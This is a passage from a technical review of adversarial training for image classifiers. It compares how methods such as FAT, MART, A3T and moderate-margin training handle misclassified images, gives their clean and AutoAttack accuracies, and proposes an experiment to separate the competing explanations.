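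FAT checks the network's prediction before each attack step. Once the prediction is wrong, the attack takes $\tau$ more steps and stops. An image that the network already misclassifies therefore gets only $\tau$ steps (none if $\tau=0$), while one that withstands the attack gets the full number.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues justified this with an upper bound on the robust error. The usual bound, cross-entropy divided by $\log 2$, is loose for confident mistakes. It is 1.15 when the correct class has a probability of 0.45 and 4.32 when it has 0.05, although each mistake counts as one error. FAT trains on the milder mistake, which gives a tighter bound. A tighter bound does not guarantee a more robust network, so the case for FAT depends on measured robustness.

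With a WideResNet-34-10 and the TRADES loss, FAT raised clean accuracy from 84.92% to 86.60%. Accuracy under PGD-20 fell from 56.61% to 55.98%, and under the CW attack from 54.47% to 54.29%. Zhang, Xu and colleagues concluded that robustness need not reduce clean accuracy, but they did not evaluate with AutoAttack.

In the ResNet-18 test mentioned earlier, Pang and colleagues started with $\tau=0$ and raised it by one at two points in training. Accuracies are in percent.

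| Epochs at which $\tau$ rises | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early stopping of the attack | 82.52 | 53.58 | 48.51 |
| 40 and 70 | 86.52 | 52.65 | 46.60 |
| 40 and 100 | 86.56 | 53.22 | 46.04 |
| 60 and 100 | 85.67 | 52.90 | 45.96 |

FAT loses at most 0.9 points of robust accuracy under PGD but 1.9 to 2.6 under AutoAttack. It gains three to four points of clean accuracy, which may be worth the lost robustness.

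### A separate limit for each image

Other methods keep the attack running but shrink the perturbation limit, epsilon. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019), by Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman, uses the same limit for every image during a warm-up of about ten epochs and then gives each image its own. *Adaptive Adversarial Training Does Not Increase Recourse Costs* (2023) explains that an image's limit grows by a constant factor when the attack fails and shrinks by a constant factor when it succeeds. An attack on a misclassified image always counts as a success, so its limit keeps shrinking. With a factor of 1.2, five epochs of misclassification would reduce the limit from 8/255 to 3.2/255.

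Customized adversarial training, which Cheng and colleagues introduced in *CAT* (2020), sets each image's perturbation limit to the smallest at which an attack fools the network. It also smooths the label in proportion to that limit, so a larger limit gives a less certain target. A misclassified image has a limit of zero, so its label is not smoothed.

*Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) gives much larger perturbations to images that are already robust. It sets the perturbation size with a fixed formula instead of searching for each image's limit.

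Raising the perturbation limit equally for all images may provide part of the benefit of per-image limits. Gowal and colleagues trained with limits of 1.1 and 1.2 times 8/255 and still tested at 8/255. Standard adversarial training could then close the gap to TRADES, especially without extra images, while TRADES did not improve in the same way. They see both larger and per-image limits as ways to trade clean accuracy for robust accuracy.

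### Reversing the attack or leaving it out

A3T, described earlier, perturbs misclassified images in the direction that makes them easier. Altinisik and colleagues also built a variant, A3T+, which adds the per-image limits and label smoothing from customized adversarial training. They reported these accuracies, in percent, for WideResNet-34-10 networks:

| Method | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
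| MART | 83.62 | 55.69 |
| Customized adversarial training | 86.16 | 55.79 |
| A3T | 88.98 | 52.07 |
| A3T+ | 87.80 | 55.59 |

The figures for customized adversarial training come from a rerun, because Altinisik and colleagues found that its inventors had mistakenly reported robust accuracy on training images instead of test images.

The AutoAttack column is probably too high. In *Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Huang, Menkovski and colleagues (2021) trained MART on the same architecture with its official code and got the same clean accuracy, 83.6%. Their network scored 56.1% under 100-step PGD and 53.7% under the CW attack. AutoAttack is normally stronger than CW, and Kanai and colleagues measured only 50.4% with it and Yang and colleagues 51.84%. The table's score of 55.69% therefore suggests a weaker attack, which may have inflated the other figures too. The table still shows a trade-off,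 with A3T 5.4 points above MART in clean accuracy and 3.6 points below it in robust accuracy.

A3T did not prevent robust overfitting either. Its accuracy under PGD-20 fell from 54.59% at the best checkpoint to 52.39% at the last. Altinisik and colleagues conclude that the treatment of misclassified images is not the main cause of robust overfitting. This is consistent with the test by Stutz and colleagues, in which reversing the attack on these images brought no improvement when training was stopped early.

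Moderate-margin adversarial training gives the best evidence for holding back. Liang and colleagues leave misclassified images unperturbed and sort the rest into three grades by their largest logit, which takes less compute than the input margin it stands in for. The perturbation limits for the grades are 5/255, 10/255 and 15/255. The loss is MART's boosted cross-entropy plus a term that keeps the logits on clean images close to those of a teacher network, which was trained with a limit of 6/255. The table shows their results, in percent, for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a close variant of it on SVHN.

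| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | SVHN, clean | SVHN, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 83.50 | 47.67 | 92.47 | 50.12 |
| TRADES | 81.57 | 48.33 | 91.25 | 53.44 |
| MART | 81.39 | 48.03 | 91.43 | 49.83 |
| Moderate-margin | 85.32 | 48.49 | 93.45 | 52.13 |

On CIFAR-10, the method beats MART by 3.9 points in clean accuracy and 0.5 points in accuracy under AutoAttack. It also beats standard adversarial training on both measures and both datasets, which FAT does not.

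But it changes four things at once, and two further experiments help separate their effects. When Liang and colleagues ranked all images together, without exempting the misclassified ones, both clean and robust accuracy fell. When they exempted the misclassified images but used one uniform limit for the rest, robust accuracy fell. So exempting the misclassified images helped, but the gain in robustness also depended on varying the limits for the rest.

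### Why hard images might do harm

The memorisation account gives a reason to hold back. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) argues that the usual training target, a probability of 1 for the correct class, is unsuitable for some perturbed images. A photograph that is already ambiguous may look even less like its class after the attack. The network cannot learn a general rule for such images, so it memorises them late in training, and its robustness on new images falls.

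Two observations support this account. Robust overfitting does not occur when epsilon is small and the labels should still fit the perturbed images. The same images are also hard for different networks, so the difficulty seems to come from the dataset.

Lee and colleagues looked at why the attack makes hard images so much harder. In a two-class linear model, the gradient on an image is proportional to one minus the probability of the correct class. If a hard image has a score of 0.5, an easy one has a score of 4, and an attack lowers both scores by 0.4, this factor rises from 0.38 to 0.48 for the hard image but only from 0.018 to 0.027 for the easy one.

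They then trained separate networks on only the 10,000 hardest and only the 10,000 easiest CIFAR-10 images. With ordinary training, the two networks had almost the same clean accuracy, 77.60% and 78.46% respectively. With adversarial training, the network trained on the easiest images reached 61.63% clean and 39.56% robust accuracy, while the one trained on the hardest reached only 19.92% clean and 8.68% robust accuracy, the latter below the 10% expected from guessing. The hard images thus contained plenty of useful information for an ordinary classifier, but almost none that remained useful under attack.

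The timing is also consistent with this explanation. When the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, the network began to fit the perturbed versions of the hardest images, and robust accuracy on the test images began to fall quickly. Accuracy on the easiest training images did not change.

Removing hard images is a crude remedy. Lee and colleagues found that robust accuracy declined again once they removed more than the hardest 20%, and the best cut-off depended on epsilon. Smoothing the labels of the hardest images instead, with about 0.9 on the correct class, improved robust accuracy by a similar amount and reduced clean accuracy less. The same smoothing on easy images lowered robust accuracy. Their final method therefore smooths each label in proportion to the image's difficulty. Customized adversarial training does the opposite and smooths labels most for the images that tolerate the largest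 perturbations.

Ge and colleagues found that the loss on clean images also affects robust overfitting. They raised the weight of the clean cross-entropy from 1 to 1.5 for the 30% of images that were hardest for the network under attack. Clean accuracy on the test set rose significantly, but robust overfitting became severe. Lowering the weight to 0.5 reduced the overfitting but also greatly lowered clean accuracy. Leaving hard images unperturbed may therefore not prevent robust overfitting, since the network can still memorise the clean versions.

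### Single-step training

Misclassified images cause a more severe problem in training with single-step attacks, where robustness can collapse within a few epochs. Gui and colleagues found that perturbing these images made training unstable but raised robust accuracy. They then tried discarding images according to their loss under attack. The table shows accuracy in percent under ten-step PGD for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

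| Images kept | Approximate number | Best checkpoint | Last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50,000 | 43.25 | 1.23 |
| Loss below 4.5 | 49,500 | 44.27 | 43.71 |
| Loss below 3 | 31,000 | 33.21 | 33.21 |
| Loss above 1.5 | 25,000 | 50.93 | 50.83 |
| Loss above 2 | 14,000 | 45.04 | 43.52 |

Discarding the roughly 1% of images with the highest loss was enough to prevent the collapse. But discarding every image with a loss above 3 lowered robust accuracy by ten points, and the best result came from discarding the easier half, those with a loss below 1.5. At a loss of 1.5, the correct class has a probability of only 0.22, so the network got most of the remaining images wrong under attack. In this experiment, hard images were the most useful, apart from a small extreme group. However, the result comes from PGD alone, and discarding the easier half lowered clean accuracy by 2.9 points.

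Gui and colleagues' own method uses both approaches. It weights the loss on misclassified images more heavily than the loss on correctly classified ones, and it adds a penalty that grows as the clean probability of the correct class falls, much like MART's. It also smooths all labels increasingly as training proceeds. Its robust accuracy was 2.8 points higher than MART's under ten-step PGD (57.63% against 54.83%) but only 0.2 points higher under the CW attack.

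Ge and colleagues instead weakened the attack on hard images, giving them a smaller step and easy images a larger one. This prevented the collapse in FastAT, a common single-step method. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 89.22%, up from 76.13% at the original method's best checkpoint before its collapse, but accuracy under AutoAttack was slightly lower, at 37.27% compared with 38.94%. The same change to GradAlign, a single-step method that already avoids the collapse, raised AutoAttack accuracy from 38.41% to 40.58% and clean accuracy by half a point.

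### How far do the two sides conflict?

"Pushing harder" can mean a larger perturbation, a larger weight or a different loss, and the methods differ in which of these they change.

| Method | Perturbation of a misclassified image | Loss on that image |
|---|---|---|
| MART | Full limit, raising the loss | Boosted cross-entropy and a large KL penalty |
| MMA training | None | Cross-entropy |
| FAT | First $\tau$ steps of the attack | Cross-entropy |
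| Instance adaptive training | Limit that keeps shrinking | Cross-entropy |
| A3T | Full limit, lowering the loss | Cross-entropy |
| Moderate-margin training | None | Boosted cross-entropy and the teacher term |
| Ge and colleagues, with TRADES | Full limit, raising the KL divergence | Cross-entropy and a small KL penalty |

The disagreement about perturbations is narrow. Wang and colleagues found that a single-step attack on misclassified images worked about as well as PGD, so a method that only weakens the attack does not contradict them. The conflict is over removing the attack entirely. This was harmful in the subset experiment, which used a fixed set of images, but not in Hua and colleagues' BulletTrain or in moderate-margin training, which update the set as the network learns.

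A weaker attack can also be combined with a larger weight on misclassified examples. Zhang, Xu and colleagues combined FAT with the MART loss and reported an improvement. Calibrated adversarial training, from Huang, Menkovski and colleagues, scales down the perturbation pixel by pixel so that it is less likely to change what the picture shows. It also weights the clean cross-entropy by $1-p_y$, which emphasises misclassified images. On the smaller of their two networks, one version reached 85.1% clean accuracy and 51.2% under the CW attack, compared with 83.0% and 49.9% for MART and 85.1% and 50.4% for FAT.

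MART's loss also pushes less on hard images than its weights suggest, because its KL penalty pulls the perturbed prediction towards the clean one, which may be wrong, as Dong and colleagues objected. If the clean predictions are held fixed for the two images in the earlier MART example, the loss for the correctly classified image is lowest when the perturbed image has probabilities of about (0.92, 0.05, 0.03), with the correct class first. For the misclassified image, it is lowest at about (0.44, 0.47, 0.10).

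With cross-entropy alone, the target probability for the correct class would be 1 in both cases. So MART pushes harder on a misclassified image but towards a much softer target, which resembles Lee and colleagues' smoothing in proportion to difficulty. In real training, the clean prediction also changes, so the target gradually sharpens.

The two sides also focus on different measures. Wang and colleagues tracked robust accuracy in the subset experiment, whereas FAT, A3T and moderate-margin training were designed mainly to recover clean accuracy. A method can improve one measure just by giving up some of the other, as FAT did in Pang and colleagues' test. To show a real advantage, it has to be more robust at the same clean accuracy.

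An experiment could separate the explanations by varying the perturbation and the loss independently while keeping the network, schedule and weight decay fixed. In each batch, the images that the current network misclassifies would get no attack, a one-step attack, a ten-step attack or a reversed attack. Each of these options would be combined with each of four losses: none (the images are dropped), plain cross-entropy, cross-entropy with smoothed labels, and MART's penalty. An equal number of images that the network only just classifies correctly would get the same treatments, providing the control group missing from the subset experiment. Every combination would need several strengths and several training runs, so that researchers could compare AutoAttack accuracy at equal clean accuracy, at both the best and the last epoch.

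If the memorisation account is right, dropping or smoothing the misclassified images should work best, with most of the benefit at the last epoch. If Wang and colleagues' account is right, the KL penalty should help even at the best epoch, and should help the misclassified group more than the control group. If both groups responded the same way, difficulty would be what matters.
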